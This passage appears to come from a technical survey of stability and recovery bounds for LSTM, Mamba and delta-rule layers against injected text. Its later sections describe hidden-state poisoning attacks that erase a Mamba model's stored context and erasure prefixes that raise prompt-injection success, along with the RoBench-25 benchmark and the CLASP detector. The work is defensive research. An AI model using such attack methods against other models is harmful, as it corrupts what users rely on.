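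But the hidden state can't exceed 0.646 × tanh(0.979) = 0.486, so the next pass starts from a total of only 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.486 = 0.343.

| Pass k | Gate ceiling | Cell ceiling c̄ | Spectral radius ρ | Recovery limit (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.646 | 0.979 | 1.010 | none |
| 1 | 0.585 | 0.465 | 0.830 | 26 |
| 2 | 0.557 | 0.280 | 0.755 | 15 |
| 20 | 0.536 | 0.165 | 0.705 | 11 |

The last column assumes an output weight of 1 and a tolerance of 0.01. By pass 20, the rows of A are (0.536, 0.306) and (0.287, 0.185).

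The limit comes from an explicit decay function. For one layer with n units, the states differ by at most 2√n s̄ when the attack ends, where s̄ is the length of the vector formed by the cell and hidden ceilings. After t more steps the difference is at most

μ(t) ρᵗ × 2√n s̄

The factor μ(t) has the same role as the overshoot constant K in a contraction bound. In the example, it is very close to 1 after the first step. The recovery limit is the smallest t from which this expression stays below the tolerance divided by the norm of the output matrix.

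We can create a severe disturbance by holding one copy of the network at input 1 and another at −1 until both settle, then giving both an input of 0. Their outputs come within 0.01 of each other after 6 steps, so the certified limit of 11 is less than twice the recovery time for this tiny network.

In a stack, a difference in a lower layer keeps feeding the layers above while it fades. For a difference that starts in layer l of L, the decay function of Yoshihara and colleagues multiplies ρᵗ, with ρ now the largest radius from layer l upward, by

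(t + L − l)! / (t! (L − l)!)

and by constants for how strongly each higher layer reacts to its input. The fraction counts the ways to divide t steps among the layers. If every radius is 0.9 and the constants are 1, a thousandfold reduction takes 66 steps in one layer. It takes 111 steps from the bottom of two layers and about 1,100 from the bottom of 24. The limit stays finite, but depth alone makes it much longer.

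Yoshihara and colleagues also use ρ in training, adding a penalty to the loss whenever a layer's ρ exceeds 1 − ε, where the designer picks ε between 0 and 0.5. A larger ε pushes training toward faster recovery. An ε above 0.5 would set a target that no layer can meet, because ρ is never smaller than f̄, and f̄ is never smaller than ½.

### Bound against measurement

In their first experiment, Yoshihara and colleagues generated 20 one-unit LSTMs with random weights, fed them a constant input of 0.5 and raised it to 1 for a single step. From pass 0 to pass 20, ρ fell by 32 percent on average, and by pass 20 the guarantee covered all 20 networks. The estimated recovery times also moved closer to the measured ones. The average errors for early passes deserve some caution, because the researchers replaced infinite limits with 100 steps so they could average them.

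The second experiment used a 22-unit LSTM that predicts the water levels in two connected tanks one step ahead. The simulated fault was a false sensor reading that lasted about ten steps. As ε rose from 0.1 to 0.5, recovery became faster and predictions less accurate. The extra passes helped much less than with the one-unit networks. This is to be expected with larger weights, because if the ceilings on the cell and the output gate are high, the hidden ceiling stays near 1 and the next pass begins almost where the last one did.

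The clearest numbers come from a separate experiment with ε = 0.05, in which Yoshihara and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training and with training on data that had random pulses of up to 10 units added to the sensor readings.

| | Ordinary training | Pulse training | Stability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| Measured recovery time | 21.31–24.39 | 4.49–4.90 | 0.86–1.04 |
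| Certified limit | none | none | 19.32 |
| Spectral radius ρ | 1.5 × 10¹¹ | 1.3 × 10⁶ | 0.948 |
| Largest output error, fault of size 1 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Largest output error, fault of size 9 | 1.23 | 5.88 | 2.80 |

Recovery time is defined as a number of steps, but the reported times aren't whole numbers and the paper gives no unit for them. If the limit and the measurements share a unit, the limit is about 19 to 22 times the measured recovery times. The pulse-trained network recovered several times faster than the ordinary one even though it failed the test by a factor of a million, so failing the test is poor evidence that a network won't recover.

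The penalty raised the mean error by over 40 percent, though the error remained tiny for tanks whose levels range from 0 to 10. The penalty did more harm during the fault itself, when a false reading of size 1 caused seven times as much error in the penalized network as in the ordinary one. A plausible reason is that a network that gives less weight to its past has to rely more on its current input. An attacker who needs only one bad output might therefore prefer to target the penalized network, despite its better recovery time.

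The task also suits the method unusually well, because the input includes the current water levels and predicting the next ones therefore takes little memory. Yoshihara and colleagues expect looser estimates and larger losses of accuracy on tasks that need longer memory.

### Less conservative tests

Control engineers have methods that give tighter bounds than products of norms. One family of methods applies to Lur'e systems, in which a linear system feeds a fixed nonlinear function and receives its output back. The proof builds an energy-like quantity that always decreases. This quantity includes integrals of the nonlinear function, so the proof can use more of the function's shape than its steepest slope.

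Hilgert and Schwung (2025), in *Stability Analysis of Soft Sensor-Based Control Systems*, tried to apply such a test to gated networks. They found that when a gate multiplies a signal and both depend on several coordinates, the integral generally depends on the path taken, so it doesn't define a single energy. They therefore changed the network so that each unit keeps a fixed, trained fraction of its old state whatever the input, and the remaining gate is added instead of multiplied.

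On a NASA dataset for predicting how long jet engines will last, the modified network had an average error of 20.65, compared with 19.41 for a GRU and 21.24 for an LSTM. That is a respectable result, but a language model modified this way could no longer use the current token to control how much it forgets.

Hilgert and Schwung then certified that a whole loop containing a simulated boiler, a controller and a three-unit network settles to an equilibrium. The certificate gives no recovery time and doesn't compare two runs under changing input. The matrix inequality to solve grows quadratically with the number of units.

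*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) directly addresses convergence between runs. One of its tests is a matrix inequality whose size depends on the linear part of the loop and the width of the network's last layer, but not on the network's depth. According to the paper, this test may be overly conservative because it doesn't fully use how the network and the rest of the system are connected.

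### From water tanks to language models

The networks in this literature are small models for control and forecasting. The fit percentages below come from different formulas, so they can't be compared between rows.

| Work | Network | Task | Property enforced | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonassi and colleagues | LSTM, 5 cells | simulated pH process | ISS | 98% fit, no unconstrained comparison |
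| Bonassi and colleagues | GRU, 3 layers of 7 units | four simulated water tanks | δISS | 97.05% fit, 97.21% without |
| Bonassi and colleagues | LSTM, 2 layers of 8 units | real brake actuator | δISS | 88.6% fit, compared only with a linear model |
| De Carli and colleagues | LSTM, layers of 88, 33 and 68 units | real packaging oven | ISS | better fit than without |
| Yoshihara and colleagues | LSTM, 22 units | two simulated water tanks | δISS | mean error 0.010, 0.007 without |

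The stability condition reduces accuracy only slightly, and De Carli and colleagues even report a gain. But their comparison favours the stable network, because they chose the layer sizes and learning rate that worked best for it and reused them for the unconstrained one. They also tested both networks on a single run of the oven. In the GRU experiment, the condition lengthened training instead of reducing accuracy, from 383 passes through the data to 640.

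Bonassi and colleagues suggest that their GRU lost so little performance because the tanks it models are stable, so the effect of the starting water levels fades over time. A document can depend on its first sentence until the end, so there is less reason to expect such a small loss in a language model.

None of these papers applies its condition to a trained language model. The closest is Miller and Hardt's work on LSTM language models that satisfy a different stability condition.

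A rough calculation suggests what would happen from trying this on an untrained LSTM layer with 1,024 units. Yoshihara and colleagues draw the starting weights uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n for n units, so the absolute values of the recurrent weights in each row add up to about 16. Even without the inputs, this puts the forget ceiling within about a ten-millionth of 1, the cell ceiling near 9 million and ρ in the millions. Further passes hardly help, because the hidden ceiling is still almost exactly 1.

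In the same untrained network, when the state and inputs are small, every gate is close to ½ and a difference between two runs shrinks by roughly a third per token. The layer would probably recover from a modest disturbance within a few dozen tokens, but the test can't certify any recovery time.

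## Does Mamba's selective update forget by construction?

Mamba computes its multipliers from the input alone, whereas an LSTM's gates also depend on the hidden state. Once the clean and attacked runs receive the same text, they multiply their states by the same numbers, so the remaining difference between the states follows a simple formula.

Consider a single entry of the state, and let a be the matching entry of the diagonal matrix A. Each shared token multiplies the difference between the runs by exp(aΔ), where Δ is the step size for that token. If the runs differ by d_0 when the attack ends, then n tokens later they differ by

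d_n = d_0 × exp(a (Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_n))

This formula is exact for differences of any size. Mamba stores the logarithm of −a, so a remains negative regardless of training, and softplus makes every Δ positive. Each multiplier therefore lies between 0 and 1, and no later text can make the difference grow.

The formula applies only from the fourth token after the attack span, when the two runs start using the same multipliers. A Mamba layer computes the step size from a small convolution that blends each token with the three before it, so the step sizes for the first three tokens after the span still depend on the attack.

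### Forgetting depends on step sizes

For a given a, how much an entry decays depends only on the sum of the step sizes, however many tokens contribute to it. With a = −1, a thousandfold reduction needs a sum of 6.9, because e^6.9 is about 1,000. Depending on the text, reaching that sum can take a few dozen tokens or several thousand.

Humphries and Midgley (2026) report in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models* that Mamba draws its initial step sizes Δ from between 0.001 and 0.1. In one of the small Mamba models they trained on stock-market orders, the final values of −a ranged from 0.912 to 17.14.

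| Step size of every token | Share kept per token, a = −1 | Tokens for a thousandfold reduction, a = −1 | The same, a = −17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.5% | 70 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 99.0% | 691 | 41 |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 6,908 | 407 |

Real text produces both large and small steps. Suppose that 1,000 benign tokens follow the attack, 50 with a step size of 0.1 and 950 with a step size of 0.001. The step sizes sum to 5.95, so about 0.26 percent of the difference remains for a = −1. The 50 tokens with large steps contribute 5 of the 5.95, and their positions among the 1,000 don't affect the result.

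Small steps have a purpose. In the exact form of the update, a token moves the state part of the way towards a target value that depends on the input:

h_t = e^{aΔ_t} h_{t−1} + (1 − e^{aΔ_t}) c_t

A token with a tiny step size therefore erases and writes almost nothing. This lets the model pass over filler without disturbing what it has stored. But if the text after an attack is filler, the model preserves the effect of the attack along with everything else. In the file of bids, 180 pages of boilerplate after the planted paragraph might remove less of its influence than two pages to which the model gives large step sizes.

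### The missing lower limit on Δ

Softplus outputs are always positive but can be arbitrarily close to zero. So for any number of tokens, some inputs produce steps so small that the difference hardly changes. The difference may persist even over an infinitely long text. For example, if the step sizes are 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, they add up to only about 1.64, and an entry with a = −1 keeps 19 percent of the difference forever.

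A Mamba layer therefore has no contraction rate below 1 that holds for all inputs. It isn't δISS either, because δISS requires a bound that shrinks with the number of tokens, whatever the text is. The layer has the weaker property that two runs on the same text never move further apart.

In a trained model, the inputs that determine the step size Δ are somewhat restricted. The vocabulary is finite and the first layer computes each step size from four tokens, so that layer has a smallest possible step. Deeper layers usually normalize their inputs, which keeps those inputs within a bounded set. Humphries and Midgley used this fact to calculate a guaranteed lower limit on Δ for a small model with softplus step sizes. In one block the smallest guaranteed value was 1.3 × 10⁻²¹. With a = −1, a thousandfold reduction would then be certain only after about 5 × 10²¹ tokens. This guarantee is too weak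 to be useful, although the real minimum could be far higher because the calculation combines worst cases that may never occur together.

Rounding in computer arithmetic can remove even that forgetting. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the largest number below 1 is about 0.996, so a multiplier of 0.999 rounds to 1 and the entry doesn't decay at all. Humphries and Midgley found that some multipliers in their softplus model could round to 1 even in the more precise 32-bit format, at the smallest step sizes their calculation allowed.

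Mamba's initial range of 0.001 to 0.1 doesn't solve the problem, since nothing holds the step sizes within it once training begins. A designer could impose a limit instead. If every step size is at least Δ_min and the slowest entry has −a = α, the layer contracts at the rate

λ = exp(−α Δ_min)

and the outputs agree within ε after at most ln(LD/ε) / (α Δ_min) tokens of shared text, counted from when the runs' multipliers agree. As before, D is the largest difference that the attack can leave and L is the Lipschitz constant of the readout. This limit holds for any benign text, filler included.

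Humphries and Midgley built such a model by replacing softplus with a function whose values stay between 0.001 and 0.1. Its slowest entry had −a = 0.912, so a thousandfold reduction takes at most 7,575 tokens. The model learned to predict price changes to some extent, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.13 with actual returns. It is unclear whether the limit reduced accuracy, because they trained each version only once and drew no conclusions from the difference between versions.

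The same limit applies to a user's instructions. With α = 1 and Δ_min = 0.001, no entry can keep more than a tenth of a value for longer than 2,303 tokens.

In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tried a closely related restriction. They capped each entry's time constant, which is roughly the number of tokens it takes to lose 63 percent of a value. On a memory task, only a cap of twice the required span preserved their robustness guarantees while keeping memory within five percentage points of an uncapped model. If the required span is 1,000 tokens, that cap is 2,000, and a value can take about 13,800 tokens to shrink a thousandfold.

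They also explain why ordinary training may never reveal a slow entry. An entry with a = −1 and a step size of 0.001 loses less than 10 percent of its value over a 100-token document, so a training penalty computed on such documents barely reflects how slowly the entry forgets. The same entry could preserve the effect of an attack for thousands of tokens once the model is in use.

### How far apart can an attack push the states?

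The decay formula starts from the difference between the two runs at the end of the attack, so a recovery limit also requires a bound on that difference. Each update takes a weighted average of the previous state and the target c_t, so if the starting state and all the targets are at most M in size, the state never exceeds M. The two runs can therefore differ by at most 2M in that entry, however long the attack lasts.

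Humphries and Midgley explain that Mamba's released code writes to the state slightly differently, keeping the same multiplier but scaling the new content by Δ itself. This enlarges the target by a factor of s/(1 − e^{−s}), where s = −aΔ. The factor is close to 1 for small steps, but it is about 5 at s = 5 and has no maximum. Bounding the state therefore requires an upper limit on Δ, but still no lower limit. Large steps inside an attack span also erase earlier text, which may itself be something an attacker wants.

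Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove bounded-input bounded-output stability for selective layers in general in *A Control-Theoretic View of Mamba on Stability and Robustness*. They treat the layer as a fixed linear system that runs in continuous time. Each token determines how long the system runs, Δ_t, before the layer records its state, but doesn't change the matrix A.

Having a fixed A matters because switching between stable matrices can produce an unstable system. Suppose one token turns a difference (d₁, d₂) into (0.5d₁ + 4d₂, 0.5d₂) and another turns it into (0.5d₁, 4d₁ + 0.5d₂). Repeating either token shrinks every difference toward zero, but alternating them multiplies some differences by more than 16 every two tokens. Mamba avoids this growth because its matrices are diagonal, so every token scales the same entries separately, without mixing them. For models that do switch between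 different matrices, Cao and colleagues give conditions under which one quadratic measure of size works for all of them.

Their second result bounds the effect of a small change in the inputs. One of the bound's two terms accounts for changes in the step sizes and grows linearly with the length of the text. Suppose each changed token alters a multiplier by up to some fixed amount. The multiplier acts on a state of size up to M, so each token can add a fixed amount to the difference between the runs. Without a lower limit on Δ, later tokens aren't guaranteed to shrink these contributions, so the bound adds them up.

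The result rules out exponential growth, but it doesn't show that the runs ever converge. For a long attack, it also becomes weaker than the simple limit of 2M. In a test by Humphries and Midgley with M = 1 and step sizes that differed by about 1 percent, a slightly sharper version of the linear bound passed 2 after 114 tokens. Cao and colleagues show that a lower limit on Δ stops the growth, but when that limit is small, the growth stops at a level inversely proportional to it.

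Humphries and Midgley remove the growth by measuring changes in Δ as ratios. A token with a small step size shrinks the existing difference only a little. But a 1 percent change to a small step also alters the multiplier only a little, so the new error and the forgetting fall together. Suppose that the step sizes in the two runs differ by at most a factor e^ρ and the targets by at most η. If the second run's targets and starting state are within M, then

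|h_t − ĥ_t| ≤ P_t |h_0 − ĥ_0| + (1 − P_t) (η + 2M(e^ρ − 1))

where P_t is the product of the multipliers so far. The second term never exceeds η + 2M(e^ρ − 1), however long the text is and however small its steps are. If the inputs are identical, ρ and η are zero and only the decay formula remains.

This bound suits small, persistent disturbances, such as those a deeper layer receives while the layers below it recover. An attacker who chooses whole tokens can easily change a step size by more than a factor of two, and beyond that point the simpler bound 2M + η is tighter. The theorem also covers only a single entry of the state. When Humphries and Midgley extended it to the output of a full Mamba block, their bounds were at least 300,000 times as large as the changes gradient-based attacks could produce.

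A complete Mamba block also contains convolutions, gates and products of several computed signals. *Mamba Sequence Modeling meets Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses Mamba to predict the behavior of machines for a controller. It outlines how to derive local Lipschitz bounds for the whole network but leaves a rigorous stability analysis of the controller to later work.

### What a non-positive Lyapunov exponent leaves open

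Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2024), in *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners*, reach a related conclusion through Lyapunov exponents. The derivative of the new state with respect to the old one is the diagonal matrix of multipliers. Multiplying these matrices over a long text and taking the average logarithm gives the largest exponent:

Λ = a_i × (long-run average of Δ)

where i is the entry that forgets most slowly. Since a_i is negative and no step size is negative, Λ can't be positive. If the average step is 0.05 and a_i = −1, the exponent is −0.05, and the difference shrinks by about 5 percent per token on average.

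In a Mamba layer, unlike in the tanh network, the exponent describes large differences as well as tiny ones, because the layer is affine.

The averaging is still a problem. A text can have an average step size of 0.05 over a million tokens and still open with 5,000 tokens whose step size is only 0.0001. An attack just before those 5,000 tokens would keep about 61 percent of its effect on an entry with a = −1 by the end of them. The exponent depends on the average step size, so it would be the same if the 5,000 tokens came last.

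An exponent of zero still allows permanent memory. The shrinking steps 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on produce an exponent of zero because their long-run average is zero. Halloran and colleagues write that nearby trajectories eventually converge whenever the exponent is zero or less, but they may not converge when it is zero. Their argument rules out exponential growth but doesn't guarantee recovery.

Their calculation also holds the step sizes and other coefficients fixed while it changes the state. That is appropriate after an attack, when both runs read the same tokens, but not during the attack, when different tokens give the two runs different multipliers.

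Halloran and colleagues studied rounding errors in their experiments because they wanted to know whether people could safely fine-tune Mamba with 16-bit numbers. They compared the accuracy of full-precision and 16-bit models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With one 16-bit format, accuracy changed by an average of 0.10 percentage points for Mamba and 0.13 for Pythia, a family of Transformers trained on the same text. With bfloat16, another 16-bit format, it changed by 0.48 for Mamba and 0.41 for Pythia. Small numerical errors evidently didn't build up into large ones, but rounding errors are much smaller than the changes an attacker can make by choosing tokens.

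### Exponential forgetting under stated conditions

*Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating* (Zubić and Scaramuzza, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, July 2026) proves something closer to recovery. It models the layer in continuous time and separates two roles that a token plays in Mamba. As the selection signal, the token determines the matrices, and as the driving input, it supplies the content that the layer writes into its state.

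Their first theorem assumes that the state has an energy V between k₁‖h‖² and k₂‖h‖². Apart from what the driving input supplies, this energy must fall by at least β‖h‖² per unit of time. If the driving input is zero, V then shrinks at a rate of at least β/k₂, which gives

‖h(t)‖ ≤ √(k₂/k₁) × exp(−βt / (2k₂)) × ‖h(0)‖

for every possible selection signal.

After the attack, the clean and attacked runs write the same content, so that content cancels in the difference between them. The difference then evolves under the selection signal alone, as if the driving input were zero, although it never is for real text. The theorem therefore also gives exponential recovery for the difference, provided that a suitable energy exists.

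Zubić and Scaramuzza's theorem on ISS makes the condition more concrete. It requires a matrix Q(t), with fixed upper and lower bounds, such that

dQ/dt + QA + AᴴQ ≤ −2δQ

for some positive δ and every selection that can occur. Here Aᴴ is the conjugate transpose of A, and the inequality compares the quadratic forms of the matrices on the two sides. The matrix that controls writing must also have bounded size. The state then obeys an ISS bound with the same decay rate for every selection signal.

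For Mamba's diagonal A, the simplest choice for Q is the identity matrix. The condition then depends on how we measure time. If time means accumulated step size, the condition holds automatically, with δ equal to the smallest −a_i. But the resulting rate is per unit of step size, and a unit may take ten tokens or a thousand. If time means the number of tokens, each token contributes the matrix Δ_t A, and the condition becomes −a_i Δ_t ≥ δ for every entry and token, which is again the lower limit on Δ.

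Zubić and Scaramuzza also study differences between two runs that a layer stores but doesn't show in its output. A layer is passive if it never releases more energy than its driving input has supplied. They show that if one quadratic energy, possibly changing over time, proves passivity for every selection signal, then any direction in the state with zero energy is invisible in the output, whatever the current token is, and the number of such directions can't decrease. No later token could then bring a zero-energy difference back into the output. They present the existence of such an energy as a strong assumption and don't claim that trained Mamba models satisfy it.

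Zubić and Scaramuzza turned the theory into a test for passivity that applies to one token at a time. The test forms a matrix from the token's coefficients, and a positive eigenvalue violates passivity. They added a penalty for positive eigenvalues to the training of SST, a forecasting model that combines a Mamba branch with an attention branch. They trained it on seven datasets, including electricity use, traffic and weather, with four forecast lengths for each.

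| Average over the 28 combinations | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean violation, clean data | 0.0358 | 0.0029 |
| Largest eigenvalue, clean data | 2.60 | 1.90 |
| Mean squared error, clean data | 0.385804 | 0.385815 |
| Mean violation, corrupted data | 0.0235 | 0.0051 |
| Mean squared error, corrupted data | 0.70808 | 0.70809 |

The penalty cut the mean violation by about 92 percent and changed the error on clean data by at most 0.018 percent in any run. But the largest eigenvalue stayed positive, so the trained models still failed the test on some tokens and the theorem's guarantee does not apply to them.

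The penalty made no measurable difference to accuracy on corrupted data. Noise, spikes, missing blocks and other faults raised the average error by about 84 percent with or without it. Zubić and Scaramuzza suggest that the rest of the network, which the penalty doesn't constrain, determines most of the increase in error. SST gives the Mamba branch only about 31 percent of the weight in its forecasts, which supports this explanation. The experiment didn't measure how long the effect of a fault lasted after the fault ended, so it can't show whether the penalty shortened recovery.

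Even a perfect score on the test would have guaranteed only slow forgetting. In these experiments, β was 0.001 and the energy was half the squared length of the state, so one part of the test requires each multiplier to be at most √0.998, or about 0.999. A thousandfold reduction at that rate takes 6,901 tokens, but the forecasting models read only 672 at a time.

### Mamba-2, Mamba-3 and delta-rule layers

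The decay formula applies to Mamba-2 with little change. Mamba-2 uses one multiplier for a whole block of the state, so every entry in the block fades at the same rate, and a difference between two runs shrinks without changing direction within the block. Halloran and colleagues explicitly extend their result to Mamba-2, where the lack of a lower limit on Δ matters just as much.

Mamba-3 uses complex multipliers, which can rotate parts of the state as well as shrink them. Rotation helps with state tracking, such as tracking whether a count is odd or even, and it doesn't change the length of the difference between two states. If the shrinking part of the multiplier is still exp(aΔ) with a < 0, that length follows the same formula as in Mamba. Humphries and Midgley's bound doesn't apply, because a rotating state is no longer a weighted average of its old value and a target.

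Rotation also makes guarantees harder to compute. A common method encloses all possible states in a box by keeping a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate. Rotation tilts the box, so a larger one is needed to contain it. Xie and Alanwar give an example in which each step shrinks the true difference by 15 percent, while the box eventually grows by 20 percent per step. Disks avoid this problem when the rotation is fixed, but they can still become much larger than the set of states they enclose if the rotation depends on the input.

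The delta-rule layers in the Kimi and Qwen models need a separate calculation. Subtracting two runs of the update for the lookup table H gives

E_t = E_{t−1} D_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ)

where E is the difference between the tables, D_t holds the fading factors, I is the identity matrix and β_t is the fraction of the error that the layer writes. The new value v_t has cancelled. If the key k_t has length 1, the matrix in brackets multiplies the part of the difference stored under that key by 1 − β_t and leaves the rest alone. For β_t between 0 and 2, and fading factors between 0 and 1, neither step can increase the size of the difference.

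The layer can therefore lose a difference much faster than Mamba when later text reuses the attacker's key. With β_t = 1, a single token removes everything the attack stored under k_t. But if no later key overlaps with the attacker's, only the fading factors reduce what the attack stored. Those factors can be close to 1, so a uniform recovery time requires an upper limit below 1 on them, just as Mamba requires a lower limit on Δ.

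Long keys can also make the difference grow in a delta-rule layer. If a key has length 2 and β_t is 1, the factor for that key is 1 − 4 = −3, so a single token can triple the difference. Mamba's multipliers stay below 1 whatever the weights are, but a delta-rule layer guarantees that the difference cannot grow only if its design also keeps β_t times the squared length of the key at or below 2.

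## Can forgetting itself be used as the attack?

Forgetting helps the user after an attack because it removes what the attacker left in the state, but during an attack it can harm the user. The input tokens determine how much of its state a selective layer keeps, so a few well-chosen tokens can erase earlier text from the state. Le Mercier and colleagues call this a hidden state poisoning attack.

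### Erasure in a few tokens

Their argument applies the contraction bound to the attack span itself. Suppose that for some set of tokens, every multiplier in the layer is at most r, a number below 1. After L tokens from this set, the old state contributes at most rᴸ times its original size to the new one. Each token also writes something new. If the last token writes a contribution of size m, that contribution outweighs what is left of the old state once

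L > log(‖h‖/m) / log(1/r)

where ‖h‖ is the size of the state before the attack. With r = 0.3 and a state 100 times as large as m, four tokens are enough. The formula has the same shape as the recovery limit, but what fades is now the user's text.

Mamba's multipliers never reach zero, so in exact arithmetic a trace of the old state always remains, but in practice rounding may erase it. In bfloat16, adding a trace of 0.001 to a new value of 1 gives exactly 1.

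The argument also applies to Mamba-2, where one multiplier near zero erases a whole block of the state. An attacker needs tokens that do this in many blocks at once, which may be harder to find.

Six tokens were enough to overwrite the state in the first layer of Mamba-2.8b. After the most effective sequence that Le Mercier and colleagues found, the state pointed in almost the same direction whether or not the model had read a text beforehand (cosine similarity 0.997, where 1 means identical directions). But the model has 64 layers, each with its own state, and most inputs that overwrote the first layer this thoroughly harmed the model's answers less than plain English sentences did.

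### What the benchmark measured

To measure the harm, Le Mercier and colleagues built RoBench-25, a test using 120 abstracts of machine-learning papers from 2025, each with two true-or-false questions. The model reads one abstract, then an attack sentence, then up to six unrelated abstracts, and then answers the questions about the first abstract. The score is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. For accuracies above one half, it equals twice the accuracy minus 1.

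| Model | Type | Score without attack | Score under seven plain-language attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8b | recurrent | 0.242 | about 0.09 on average |
| Mamba-2-2.7b | recurrent | 0.117 | 0.058 to 0.267 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Transformer | 1.000 | 0.998 on average |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | hybrid | 1.000 | 0.992 to 1.000 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | hybrid | 0.892 | 0.683 to 1.000 |

Under attack, Mamba-2.8b's accuracy fell from 62 percent to about 55 percent, when guessing would give 50. Its score fell by 62 percent on average, which makes the drop sound larger than it is. Across 960 questions in four versions of the prompt, five of the seven attacks lowered accuracy by 5.0 to 8.1 percentage points, too much to put down to chance. The other two lowered it by less than 2 points. One of those two at first seemed to make every answer wrong, because the scoring script cut off the first letter of each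 answer.

Mamba had little performance to lose, partly because nobody had trained it to follow instructions. Fixed-size memory also limits performance on such tests, even without an attacker. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) found that the number of associations a model can retrieve grows roughly in proportion to the size of its state.

The low starting score also complicates the comparison with Transformers. Pythia-2.8b, a Transformer of the same size, did not get worse under attack, but its score was already close to chance. Le Mercier and colleagues therefore added SmolLM3, whose score stayed near 1 throughout. But SmolLM3 has had instruction training, and they know of no open Mamba model of similar size that has, so some of the gap between SmolLM3 and Mamba may come from that training.

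An instruction to forget the earlier text lowered Mamba's accuracy by 7.5 points, and a sentence of the same form with a promise to keep that text lowered it by 5.4. If Mamba were only obeying the instruction to forget, the second sentence should have done no harm. This suggests that the form of the sentence matters more than its meaning.

Most of the original sentences failed against Mamba-2, but in a search for more effective ones, 37 of 95 attempts reduced its accuracy to chance. This was a small drop, since its accuracy started at 56 percent.

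### Evidence from hybrids

Jamba withstood every plain-language attack. It scored zero under one optimised attack, but so did Pythia, which has no recurrent state to poison. That attack contained a special control token, and Le Mercier and colleagues describe the result as a mixed failure that may have little to do with recurrence.

They put more weight on a second benchmark, which tests whether a model obeys an order hidden in its input. Adding an erasure-style prefix raised the attacker's success rate from 0.49 to 0.74 on Jamba and from 0.40 to 0.51 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, a Transformer. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama, the rate fell from 0.27 to 0.17. But one part of the prefix used alone multiplied the success rate by about 1.46 on both Jamba and the larger Llama. Because the benchmark measures obedience, a higher success rate doesn't show that Jamba's state lost anything.

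Nemotron-3-Nano, which has 23 Mamba-2 layers and 6 attention layers, scored at or above its starting level under six of the seven attacks. The other attack lowered its accuracy from about 95 to 84 percent. Nobody has reported a search for stronger attacks on this model, so 0.683 may not be its worst possible result.

### Converging without regaining

An erasure attack doesn't violate any recovery theorem. Suppose the state has a single entry, which the rule on page 3 of the file of bids sets to 1. The attack multiplies it by 0.001, and every later token multiplies it by 0.99. After n later tokens, the clean run holds 0.99ⁿ and the attacked run holds a thousandth of that. The two runs come within 0.01 of each other after 459 tokens, so the recovery time is finite and a certificate based on λ = 0.99 is correct. But by then the clean run has also lost more than 99 percent of the rule, and the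 attacked run has recovered none of it.

The loss shows up if we instead compare two files that have opposite rules on page 3, stored as +1 and −1, and contain the same attack. The model's two states are 2 apart before the attack and 0.002 apart after it. Contraction only puts an upper limit on this distance, but a guarantee against erasure needs a lower limit.

A designer could require the state to keep at least 90 percent of each entry at every token. Ten attack tokens would then leave at least 35 percent of the distance, but 100 could still reduce it to 0.003 percent. The requirement would also slow the removal of anything the attacker had written. For long attacks, the rule is safe only if a copy is stored outside the state.

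### Attention as a second copy

In a hybrid, the attention layers can hold that copy. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, hid a fact in texts of up to 4,096 tokens and asked three hybrids, Jamba-Mini-1.6 and two RecurrentGemma models, to find it. With attention switched off, they never found it, even when the prompt repeated the text and the question. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a small hybrid with 20 attention heads and 492 recurrent ones. Disabling any one of 11 attention heads lowered accuracy on a retrieval task below 0.7, while only 5 of the recurrent heads had that effect.

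If the recurrent layers contribute so little to looking up facts, erasing their state can't lower scores much on a test of looking up facts. This is probably one reason Jamba's scores were near-perfect, so they offer only limited reassurance. Without attention, Jamba lost about 42 points on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, but fewer than 10 on GLUE, a set of simpler language tasks. The recurrent layers evidently help with tasks that RoBench-25 doesn't test.

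Attention may not reach back far enough, either. Each attention layer in RecurrentGemma covers only the latest 2,048 tokens, so by page 120 it could no longer attend directly to a rule from page 3. Attention that still covers page 3 also covers the attacker's paragraph, which makes a recovery bound for the whole model harder to prove.

### Detecting an erasure

Software can also screen a document before the main model reads it. *CLASP* (Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, 2026) runs each document through a separate copy of Mamba-2.8b and feeds measurements of its layer outputs to a classifier, which rates every token. The document is flagged if any token is rated suspicious enough. The paper tests the detector on 2,483 résumés, each in a clean version, a version with attack sentences and a version with supposedly harmless sentences of similar form.

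The CLASP detector's results depend heavily on whether it was trained on similar attacks. Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of attacks found), was 99.3 percent on attack sentences that also appeared in its training data. When a whole family of attacks was left out of training, the score averaged 91.6 percent. For the hardest family it was 82 percent, with a precision of 82 percent and a recall of 83 percent.

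For that family, CLASP missed 17 percent of the poisoned résumés and raised a false alarm on about 9 percent of the clean ones. A third of the test files contained an attack. If only one résumé in 100 contained one, about eleven in twelve alarms would be false. Performance in practice could be even worse, because the researchers chose the alarm threshold using the test files. They tested only résumés and did not test attackers who knew about the detector.

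CLASP also labels as harmless the sentence with a promise to keep the earlier text, even though it lowered Mamba's score by 5.4 points. Training on this label pushes the detector to let through an input that does damage.

The link between layer outputs and damage is less certain than it first appeared. Le Mercier and colleagues report a correlation of −0.97 between the output size of Mamba's block 29 and the benchmark score. But the attack that produced the largest output is the one whose answers were cut off, and with correct scoring it barely lowered accuracy, so the true correlation across the seven attacks must be much weaker.

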